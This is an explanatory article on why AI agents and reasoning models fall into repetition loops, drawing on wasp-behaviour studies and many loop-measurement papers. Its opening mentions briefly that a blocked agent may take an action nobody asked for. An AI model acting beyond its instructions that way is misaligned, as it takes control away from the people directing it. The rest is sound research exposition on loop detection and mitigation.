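# How AI agents get stuck in repeated routines, and how they break out of them

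## What an agent's loop is and when repetition becomes a failure

An AI agent is a language model that software runs repeatedly with access to tools, so that the model can take an action, see the result and act again. Programs that write and test code work this way, as do assistants that search the web or operate a computer. An agent may get stuck repeating a command that did not help until it reaches its step limit. A blocked agent may also take an action that nobody asked for.

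Suppose a user asks an agent for the total of the March budget, which is in a spreadsheet somewhere on their computer. The harness, a program around the model, combines the request, general instructions and a description of each tool into a text called the context, which is the model's entire input when it picks its next step. The model responds with a tool call to search the folder "reports" for the name "budget-march". The harness runs the search, gets "no match", adds the call and the result to the context, and sends the longer text back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model writes a message to the user instead, which ends the cycle.

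Codex sends the whole conversation each time it calls the model, and each new context begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The failed search can influence the next step only if it is in that text. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in, so once the conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. Anything dropped in this compression is no longer available to the agent.

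The model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability in a given context. After "no match", a policy might make a second search of "reports" very likely and a search of "archive" less likely. Bolin calls the whole cycle "the agent loop", and in that sense a loop is how agents normally work. "Loop" also has a narrower meaning, a failure in which the agent repeats an earlier action and gets the same result, so it learns nothing new.

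### The digger wasp

The stock example of an endless routine is the digger wasp Sphex. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the example to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. The wasp feeds its young on paralysed crickets. It drags a cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes down alone, comes back up and pulls the cricket in. While one wasp was below, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. The wasp came up, brought the cricket back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and it responded the same way every time.

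Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, retold the story in 1963 and likened the wasp's behaviour to subroutines in a computer's memory. In *Sphex*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge at length and coined the word "sphexishness" for the mechanical quality the wasp seemed to show. He proposed that consciousness means having the opposite quality to the highest possible degree. The philosopher Daniel Dennett returned to the wasp over some thirty years and asked whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

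Real wasps repeat the routine less reliably than this. Fabre found another colony of the same species whose wasps, after two or three rounds, took the cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in. George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists, tried the test on a related species around 1900, and on each of three days their wasp dropped the routine after at most seven rounds. In the most thorough test that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen wrong places in turn. Twelve wasps repeated their visit all fifteen times, ten broke out and pulled the prey in from a wrong place, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. In a retest of fourteen wasps, four stayed stuck and five broke out.

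The popular version omitted the contrary results early on. Wooldridge's likely source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, gave Fabre's forty rounds and the Peckhams' different outcome in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge repeated only the forty rounds. *Case Study*, an NC State teaching page, likewise uses Fabre's experiment to illustrate behaviour that is "highly rigid and stereotypic".

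Brockmann judged rechecking the burrow almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily lodges in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards. In a 1959 study, Walter Teschner found that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round before they grab the prey. So the routine works well when nobody keeps moving the cricket. Hofstadter joked that perhaps the experimenter was the one in the rut, and he was partly right, because the forty rounds happened only because Fabre kept moving the cricket and the wasp kept rechecking the burrow.

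An agent's harness contains routines with the same weakness. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and these assumptions become outdated as models improve. For example, Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, but a later model may not need these resets.

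### Why an unchanged state repeats

A short argument covers both the wasp of the story and a stuck agent. Write $s_t$ for the complete state just before step $t$: the context, the model with its settings, and the part of the world that the tools can reach. Suppose that the same complete state always leads to the same action with the same effect, so that a fixed function $F$ takes each state to the next:

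$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$$

Suppose also that the action leaves the state unchanged, so that $F(s_t) = s_t$. Then $s_{t+1} = s_t$, and the system repeats the same action forever. It cannot give up after a certain number of failures, because a count of failures would be part of the state, and the state would then change with each attempt. The wasp's loop is slightly longer, because the state recurs only after several steps (fetch the cricket, go down, come up, find it gone), and then the whole round repeats.

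The argument applies exactly to the file agent if its harness gives the model only the user's request and the latest result. After the first search, the context consists of the request and "no match". If the model always responds to that context by searching "reports", and the result is again "no match", the context is the same as before and the model searches "reports" again.

In a harness like the one in Codex, every failed search changes the state by making the context longer, but agents still loop. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found loops in 29% of one small model's runs, even when the model could see the full record. A policy can choose the same action in different contexts, so a record of two failed searches only helps if the model acts differently after two failures than after one. A real agent can therefore loop without returning to an identical state, as long as the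 changes in its state don't affect its next action.

An agent can get out of a loop only if the world changes, its choices become partly random, or its memory or policy changes.

In the simplest case, the world changes. A colleague saves the budget into "reports", and the same search that failed a minute ago now finds it. Brockmann's most persistent wasps got out this way. At the end of the series, Brockmann left the prey where the wasp had put it, and the wasp always drew it in.

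Chance can enter through the way a model produces text. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and for each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate token $i$. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raising the temperature, $T$, evens out the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the candidates with the best scores. As $T$ approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches one. Always choosing that candidate is called greedy decoding, and it makes the action a fixed function of the context, which is the argument's premise.

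Suppose the file agent's next call depends on a single token, the folder name, and that at a temperature of 1, "reports" has a probability of 0.9 and "archive" 0.1. Under greedy decoding, the forgetful agent never searches "archive". At a temperature of 1, it takes ten calls on average to do so, because an event with probability $p$ at each step takes $1/p$ steps on average to occur. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the probability of "archive" to 0.25 and reduces the average to four calls, while lowering it to 0.5 increases the average to 82. These figures assume that the probabilities stay the same from call to call, but they may change as the record of failed searches grows. Leaving the loop also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the budget file, which may be in neither folder.

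Memory can lead the agent to try something else. If the harness keeps the failed search in the context, or the user types that the file has moved, the model receives different input and may search "archive" instead. Compressing the context can undo this, because a summary that omits the failed search puts the agent back roughly where it was before the search, with "reports" again the obvious place to look.

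Changing the policy can break the loop even when the text stays the same. An operator can swap in another model, or further training can lower the probability of a second search after "no match". The agent then turns to "archive" in the same context where it used to repeat the search.

### Which repetitions count

Nobody can compare the complete states of a real agent and its surroundings, so a usable definition has to work from the log of a run. Chen and colleagues compare calls and results. They rewrite each tool call $a_t$ in a standard form $\kappa(a_t)$, so that differences of formatting drop out, and pair it with its result $o_t$:

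$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

Step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. A run loops if it contains at least one such step.

Their example comes from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, working on a task about clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. The agent ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. The second and third searches are looping actions. The agent later broke the loop itself by calling the tool to mark the server.

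The file agent loops under this rule as soon as it searches "reports" a second time and again gets "no match". One repeat anywhere in the run is enough, so the rule also counts a harmless double check as a loop. A looping run can still succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, completed about half of its looping runs.

The rule does not count a repeated call that returns a new result, so it allows useful repetition. An agent that has started a long download may check its progress every minute and get back 40%, then 70%, then a message that the file is ready. Engineers call this polling. The rule works less well if the server only ever returns "pending", because two such results have the same signature even though the second shows that the job was still unfinished a minute later. Whether it makes sense to check again depends on whether the result can change without the agent's help,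 which the signature doesn't show. A job on a server can finish by itself, but a search of a folder that only the agent writes to will return the same result until the agent changes the folder.

The rule can also miss a real loop. If every error message includes a timestamp or a random request number, an agent can make the same failing call a hundred times, and a program that compares the exact text will count each result as different.

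*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents, defines loops by the state of the environment, not the text of the results. A cycle is a stretch of a run that leaves a state and comes back to it, with no shorter cycle inside it. A single action that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. A cycle becomes a loop only if the agent immediately repeats it. Suppose the file agent moves into "archive", finds nothing, moves back up and tries "finance". It has completed one cycle and then taken a new route, which is normal when searching. If it had instead gone straight back into "archive" and come up again, it would have been in a loop.

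Even after several identical rounds, an agent may try something new. Teschner watched a wasp on a steep slope bring its caterpillar up to the nest six times, each time failing to grab it fast enough while turning round. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped the caterpillar in the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with its legs while turning. An observer who left after the sixth attempt would have reported another wasp stuck in a routine, like Fabre's.

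The two definitions give different results for an agent that alternates between actions. Suppose it searches "reports", then "archive", then "reports" again, without changing anything on the disk. Each search is then a cycle of one step, and no two neighbouring cycles are the same. Under a literal reading of *TIDE*'s definition, this is not a loop, however long the alternation continues. Chen and colleagues' rule marks the third search if it returns the same result as the first.

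Neither definition covers an agent that is stuck without repeating itself. The file agent might search the "reports" folder for "budget-march", then "march-budget", then "budget_03", and so on through every spelling it can produce. Each call is new, so there is no loop, but the agent won't find the file because it is in another folder. *TIDE* reports the same pattern in FrozenLake, a game where the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Tasks with many loops tended to go badly, but in some tasks the agents hardly looped and still made little progress.

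## Why a reasoning model repeats the same text

An agent's tool calls are text, and many models also write out their reasoning before making one. A model can get stuck in this reasoning and repeat a sentence until it reaches its length limit, so it never makes the call. Researchers studied this fault before language models could use tools, when the models mostly continued text they were given.

### How repetition feeds on itself

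In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of web pages. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28% of texts written by people. When the model continued a news story about English-speaking unicorns using a similar method that also looks for highly probable text, it wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over.

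Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the most probable text is so bad because people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing keeps moving to less predictable, more informative words. A program that always picks the most likely word doesn't do this. They also noticed that a phrase became more probable each time it occurred.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition changes a model's predictions in *Learning to Break the Loop*. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested thousands of sentences this way, repeating each one up to 100 times. After a single repeat, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further repeats until it levelled off. It rose even for strings of random words, but it rose faster for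 sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so it is especially likely to get stuck repeating its own output.

A model's habit of repeating itself may come from its training text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training data and repetition in its output. Self-reinforcement better explains why a loop lasts than why a capable model enters one.

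### How often reasoning models loop

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. They counted an answer as looping if any string of 30 tokens occurred in it at least 20 times. They used this strict rule because, when they tried 10 tokens and 10 occurrences, nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as an algebraic expression needed repeatedly in the solution.

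Every model looped at a temperature of zero. DeepSeek made three of them by training Qwen models of different sizes on the output of its much larger R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 49% for the model with 7 billion and 37% for the one with 32 billion.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as rarely, so the extra loops must come from errors in what the student learned.

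Harder problems also produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the 20 easiest. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easier problems. They often solved an easy problem and then kept repeating that they were about to present the answer.

### When the next step is hard to learn

Suppose the teacher, partway through a proof, usually takes the next step but sometimes restates a fact it has already established. A student can easily learn to restate the fact because it is in the text. The right next step depends on the problem, and a small student may be unable to tell it apart from other plausible steps.

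Pipis and colleagues turn this into a proposition. There are $n$ kinds of context, all equally common. In a context of kind $i$, the training data contain the hard action $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and an easy action $a_0$ with probability $p$. The student can't tell the kinds of context apart, so it must use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them. Training looks for the values that minimise the average loss:

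$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to one. Under that constraint, the loss is lowest when each action's probability equals its overall share of the training data:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The easy action keeps its full probability because it appears in every kind of context, while each hard action becomes less likely as $n$ grows because it appears in only one.

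If $p = 0.3$, the teacher makes progress with probability 0.7, so under greedy decoding it always does. When the student can't distinguish between $n$ steps, it gives the right one a probability of $0.7/n$. With two such steps that is 0.35, still more than the 0.3 for restating the fact. With three it is about 0.23, so the student restates the fact. It then faces much the same choice, so it may well restate the fact again.

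Restating becomes the student's most likely choice in this example because the probability of making progress is now split among several steps. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but the student chooses the safe option, restating, with probability 0.3, just as the teacher does.

One test of the idea used small networks that learned to walk through a graph. Each graph had a start, a fork and five branches of four steps each, with the goal at the end of one branch. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right branch at the fork is hard to learn, while every other move is easy. A network that can't distinguish the branches should split the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each a probability of 0.14, and give the jump back 0.3.

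Under greedy decoding, the trained network often went back and forth between the start and the fork. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. When the branches were only two steps long, the same network learned which one to take and the loops almost disappeared. Smaller networks still looped on the short branches. A two-layer network returned from the fork to the start about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer network about 53 times. This may be one reason small language models loop more.

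Something similar happened when OpenThinker3-1.5B worked on a problem about grouping twelve letters into pairs, each written in alphabetical order. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then endlessly repeated that each word is the sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations each from this student model and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight. This result fits the proposition, although nobody can count how many steps the student was confusing with the right one.

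### When the same mistake comes back

A student can also loop when no step is hard. Suppose five approaches to a problem are equally promising and the teacher picks each with probability 0.2. The student learns these probabilities with small errors, giving one approach 0.21 and another 0.19. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so the student takes the 0.21 approach. If the errors changed each time the student returned to the decision, it would eventually try other approaches. Pipis and colleagues found that the errors tend to stay the same, so the student tends to repeat its earlier choice.

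In this version of the graph task, each training walk followed a randomly chosen branch to its end and, if it was the wrong one, went back to the fork to try again. The trained network ranked the same branch first on 80% of consecutive visits to the fork, compared with about 20% if its errors were unrelated. Its second choice was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Under greedy decoding the network never takes its second choice, so copying its earlier moves can't fully explain the repetition. The network reached the goal in 44% of cases.

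When OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, it kept making the same mistake about the sum of the digits, running into a contradiction and starting again. When the teacher model continued from the first contradiction, it found the error in all five attempts.

Later in the same solution, the student got stuck listing sums of three digits. This time, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations also looped. The text already contained several rounds of repetition by then, and Pipis and colleagues suggest that a confused history may impair even a better model. An agent's record of failed tool calls is this kind of history.

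Self-reinforcement makes a loop harder to leave once it has begun, whatever started it. A network may learn this behavior from very little training data. When one in a thousand training walks only went back and forth between the start and the fork, the network's probability of going back climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. The probability did not climb when the training data had no such walks.

### Loops in meaning and loops in wording

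In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks meant to provoke loops, with 100 tasks of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division and Newton's method. The others are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, routes through grids, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. At a temperature of 0.6, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model looped on 62% of these tasks, but on only 2 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025.

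Duan and colleagues distinguish number loops, in which a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. Number loops occurred in every type of model, including those with no training in reasoning. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. At the same temperature, the open reasoning models produced them on 4% to 45% of the tasks, compared with less than 3% for the other open models. Reasoning text is full of backtracking and restating, so the model has many easy ways to return to what it has already written.

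The number-loop figures may include some correct answers. One sample task is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes one digit per token, the rule counts that answer as a loop.

Commercial models looped less often. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, nearly always with numbers. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

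Statement loops often begin when a model can't solve a problem but keeps trying. It writes more and more sentences that open with "Wait" or "But". To see what happens before the wording repeats, Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of a solution into 200 groups according to the network's internal activity. In the looping solutions they examined, the sentences started to cycle through the same few groups while their wording was still new. A program that compares exact text would have missed this early stage of the loop. It would also miss the file agent that tries one spelling after another in the wrong folder.

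A model can fail a task solely because it keeps repeating the same ideas, even if the wording varies. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes models that had to reason about a short story and then write a review of it. In 3,551 of 4,007 failed runs, the model kept producing similar fragments of review and never reached the final report. About 96% of these loops occurred under three of the fourteen criteria, all three of which encouraged the model to list things.

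Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. In the two models they studied closely, attention was concentrated on the beginning of the text and the latest tokens, so a graph of it looks like a V. This works well in ordinary writing, but in a loop the latest tokens are all repeats, which makes the model more likely to repeat again. This mechanism may plausibly explain the effect that Xu and colleagues measured, but the evidence is correlational, since the attention pattern was observed during loops alongside other changes in the network.

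The same internal activity can give a warning. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is higher the more the network's state resembles a loop. A running total then collects the excess over the average score in normal text, $r$:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

One suspicious sentence has little effect on the total, but a series of them raises it. The method raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the wording began to repeat, on average about 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal solutions.

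The test sets contained roughly as many loops as normal solutions, which makes the method look better than it would if loops were rarer. If only one run in twenty looped, about one in seven alarms from even the best of these detectors would be correct. That may be accurate enough to justify a minor response, such as a closer check, but not to justify stopping the run.

### Whether larger models loop less

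Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant link between size and looping. Much of the disagreement disappears once the two kinds of loop are separated. These are the shares of LoopBench tasks with each kind, at a temperature of 0.6, for two families of models that Duan and colleagues tested:

| Model | Parameters | Number loops | Statement loops |
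|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen students | 7 billion | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| | 14 billion | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| | 32 billion | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| | 14 billion | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| | 32 billion | 26.4% | 4.3% |

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both families, as Pipis and colleagues would expect. Number loops don't, and in Qwen3 they become more common. The contest problems that Pipis and colleagues used rarely require hundreds of digits, so their results provide little evidence about number loops.

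Comparing all models at once also hides the effect of size, because training makes a bigger difference. A newer DeepSeek student with 8 billion parameters had statement loops on 6.3% of the tasks, far less often than the older one with 32 billion. The methods differ too, since Duan and colleagues applied a mild penalty against repeated tokens to the open models and Pipis and colleagues applied none.

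*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) has findings consistent with those of Pipis and colleagues. It counts a loop when a model keeps resuming from a point it has already found to be wrong. On the 2025 AIME problems under greedy decoding, such loops appeared in 83% of failed solutions from a student model with 1.5 billion parameters and 52% of those from one with 7 billion.

A larger model can loop more than a smaller one from the same family, and which one loops more can depend on whether the model reasons first. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, released in 2026, by asking for long factual lists, such as the episodes of a television series. With reasoning switched on, the largest model, with 31 billion parameters, looped in 13 of 64 answers and each of the smaller ones in 6. With reasoning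 switched off, the largest looped only once and the others between 4 and 8 times. These are not typical rates, because the test used just eight prompts, several of them known to cause trouble.

Larger models seem to loop less when their size lets them learn the next step. Size helps less when a task calls for endless digits or a fact that the model doesn't have. Pipis and colleagues suspect that a model of any size may loop if a problem is hard enough.

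### Why a higher temperature helps but does not cure

Raising the temperature reduces looping in most tests. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model looped on 92% of LoopBench at a temperature of 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. Its statement loops fell from 61% to 4%, and its number loops from 31% to 15%. In Phi-4-reasoning, however, number loops rose from 20% to 39%. Duan and colleagues changed other sampling settings along with the temperature, so temperature may not account for all of the reduction.

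In the graph task, a higher temperature lets the student get past the fork, but it still picks the right branch less often than the teacher. The student assigns a probability of 0.3 to jumping back to the start and 0.14 to each of the five branches, so under greedy decoding it always jumps back. At a temperature of 1, it takes the right branch 14% of the time, compared with 70% for the teacher. If wrong branches lead back to the fork, the student needs about seven visits on average to choose correctly, and the teacher needs about 1.4.

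Raising the temperature further barely helps. At a temperature of 2, the right branch has a probability of 15%, and at any temperature it stays below one in six (about 17%), because temperature makes the options' probabilities more equal without changing their ranking. The student would have to learn which branch is right, and sampling more randomly doesn't provide that information.

Pipis and colleagues tested a version of the task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the trained network's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal 72% of the time. In the task with five equally good branches, the learned probabilities were nearly right, so a little randomness was enough for the network to keep its walks as short as the teacher's and reach the goal about 99% of the time.

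When GPT-2 sampled at random from its full range of probabilities, only 0.22% of its texts ended in loops, but many were incoherent, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together have a fair chance of being picked. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed top-p sampling, now a common setting, which samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9.

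Top-p sampling can trap a model in a loop. It limits the model's choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.9 or more, that token is the only one in the set, so the model always picks it. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) fed repeated passages to eleven open models and calculated what top-p sampling at 0.9 would do. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the passages had no token at which the model could leave the loop. Without the cut-off, this was true of none of them.

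A small chance of escape at each token may not be enough either. The chance that a loop continues is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Suppose a looping sentence has ten tokens and the model continues it with probability 0.99 at each one. The chance of 50 more copies is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%. If self-reinforcement raises the probability to 0.9999, the chance is 95%. Randomness therefore works best early, before repetition has made each token nearly certain. In Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B wrote lists, tables and other structured text at a temperature of 0.6. With its developers' recommended settings, which include top-p, 59 of 360 outputs looped until they hit the length limit. With no cut-off on which tokens could be sampled, 53 still did, and 24 did at a temperature of 1.

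### Stopping the repetition without finishing the task

The Gemma 4 models looped even when tested at a temperature of 0.7. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry. Lazaridis and colleagues changed a small number of components inside each model to suppress such loops. On new random seeds and mostly reworded prompts, looping answers fell from 46 of 384 to 12.

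When the answer limit was between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often failed in a different way. They spent thousands of tokens on a fact they couldn't recall, such as an episode title, correcting themselves and starting over. One model wrote "I am looping" and carried on. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping. Some of these runs eventually repeated the same wording, but others kept rephrasing until they reached the limit, so a count of exact repeats missed them.

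Removing repetition doesn't always get a model to finish its output. On a set of 400 prompts, 181 outputs from Qwen3.5-4B, another 2026 model, contained repeated passages. Further training against repetition removed the repeats from all 181, but 113 of them still ran to the token limit without finishing.

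## How the record of past actions leads an agent to repeat them

When a tool call fails, the error message in the context gives the model a reason to try something else. But the context also contains the failed call, word for word, and the model may copy it and make the same call again.

### Copying a call that has just failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which effect is stronger in small models. Let $C$ be the context before a call $a$ that is going to fail, and let $o$ be the error message. Once the harness has added both, the context is $C \oplus (a, o)$. If $\pi(a \mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes $a$ in context $C$, the corrective gain of the record is

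$$G(a) = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

The gain is positive if the model became less likely to make the same call again, and negative if it became more likely. If the file agent's probability of searching "reports" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after the search returns "no match", the gain is $\log 3$, or about 1.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A rise from 0.3 to 0.9 gives a gain of about −1.1 nats.

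To separate the effect of the call's wording from the effect of the message, Gumaan built another context in which a neutral reply $n$ follows the call. It acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked. This splits the change into a copying part and a meaning part:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, n)) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o)) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, n))$$

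The two parts add up to $-G(a)$. In a model that responded strongly to error messages and had no tendency to copy, the copying part would be near zero and the meaning part strongly negative.

Gumaan tested six models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main environment, ToolShed, is a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as managing files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan added a typical mistake to each of a set of correct tool calls, such as a missing argument or a plural in the tool's name. All the models saw the same faulty calls, so larger models did not face rarer or harder mistakes than smaller ones. In the other environment, the three smallest models had to repair short Python programs, and the Python interpreter produced the error messages.

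The gain was negative for every model in both environments. In ToolShed it averaged −17.4 nats, of which copying accounted for 14.5, or 83%. The meaning part was also negative, so the error message made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the message made the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the effect of copying was typically about 60 times as strong.

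A change of 17.4 nats multiplies a probability by about 35 million. An increase this large is possible only because the models would almost never have written these exact faulty calls unprompted. The faulty call's share of the combined probability of four candidates (itself, the correct call and two other wrong ones) is easier to interpret. That share rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. The share after the failure was 0.88 in the smallest model and 0.25 in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, the models never wrote the faulty call before the failure, but afterwards they reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases. Nearly all of those cases came from one family, SmolLM2.

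Copying also made the correct call more likely, because it shares most of its tokens with the faulty one. But the correct call gained only 4.3 nats, so the faulty call gained about 13 nats relative to it.

Gumaan found no measurable change in how likely an agent was to repeat a failed call when the error message was shortened to the name of the error, when it included a hint naming the right argument, or when the agent was told not to repeat failed calls. A second copy of the call in the record did make a repeat more likely, by 0.7 nats when the error message quoted the call, as many programs' messages do, and by 3.3 nats when the same call had failed twice. Xu and colleagues measured the same self-reinforcement in ordinary text.

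Removing the wording of the call worked much better. The effect fell by 76% when the harness replaced the call with a short description, such as a note that an attempt to create an event had failed because of a badly formatted argument. A note that only mentioned a failed attempt reduced the effect at least as much.

### What happened when a small agent ran freely

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work on 24 office tasks with up to six steps each, under greedy decoding. The harness treated failed calls in six different ways:

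| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keep both and forbid repeats in the instructions | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keep both and block the exact call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replace the call and block it | 33% | 7% | 4% |
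| Delete the call and the error | 33% | 80% | 67% |

With so few tasks, the drops in repetition from the instruction and from the description are within the margin of error. Blocking clearly reduced repetition. Whenever the model has written all but the last token of a failed call, the harness prevents it from writing the last one.

None of the treatments that acted on the call itself raised the success rate. In one task, the agent made a faulty call to write a file and then repeated it four times. With repeated calls blocked, it made the same faulty call but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The exact repeats stopped, but the agent still didn't write the file. This model also had a more basic problem, since in 18% of its actions it wrote prose where the harness expected a call.

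Deleting the failed attempt produced by far the most repetition, because it returned the agent to the context that had led to the call. Zhanfu Yang had recommended clearing the context in an earlier 2026 paper, which, according to Gumaan, found that retries go wrong more often when the failed attempt is still visible. That advice makes more sense at a higher temperature. Under greedy decoding, the agent will repeat the call unless something in the context changes, and Gumaan's measurements suggest that for a small model, the change should not be the addition of a verbatim copy of the failed call.

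### Imitating earlier replies

An agent can also fall into a pattern without any call failing. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that when a model writes, say, the tenth token of a new reply, it attends strongly to the tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. This pattern appears as diagonal lines on a plot of attention. Attention to the model's own replies kept growing with the number of rounds, while attention to incoming observations stayed about level.

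Wan and colleagues call this tendency to repeat past actions conversational inertia. They suggest that it comes from a useful skill, the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. An agent's past replies look like worked examples, so the model may copy them whether or not they were any good.

One study compared three ways of managing the history in eight environments, including a maze, household tasks, an online shop and the number puzzle 2048. The first kept the full history. The second kept a window of the last six rounds, dropping the oldest round each time a new one was added. The third, called clipping, repeatedly let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to the latest one. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with the full history, 64.9 with the window and 68.9 with clipping. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.6, 66.0 and 71.1, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B scored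 about ten points higher with either the window or clipping than with the full history.

Qwen3-8B scored 68.8 points when a summary replaced the old rounds, almost the same as with clipping. Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries helped mainly by removing old replies and that the summaries' content added little.

A shorter history could help just by being shorter, so a test in the maze varied what the history contained. The agent always started from the same position, but the record of its first four moves showed either a direct route (left, left, up, up) or back-and-forth movement (right, left, right, left). With the back-and-forth record, the agent scored 3.1 with the six-round window and 32.8 with clipping. Those four moves drop out of a six-round window after a few steps, but by then the agent has replaced them with similar moves. Clipping leaves only one move in the record, which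 is too few to show a back-and-forth pattern.

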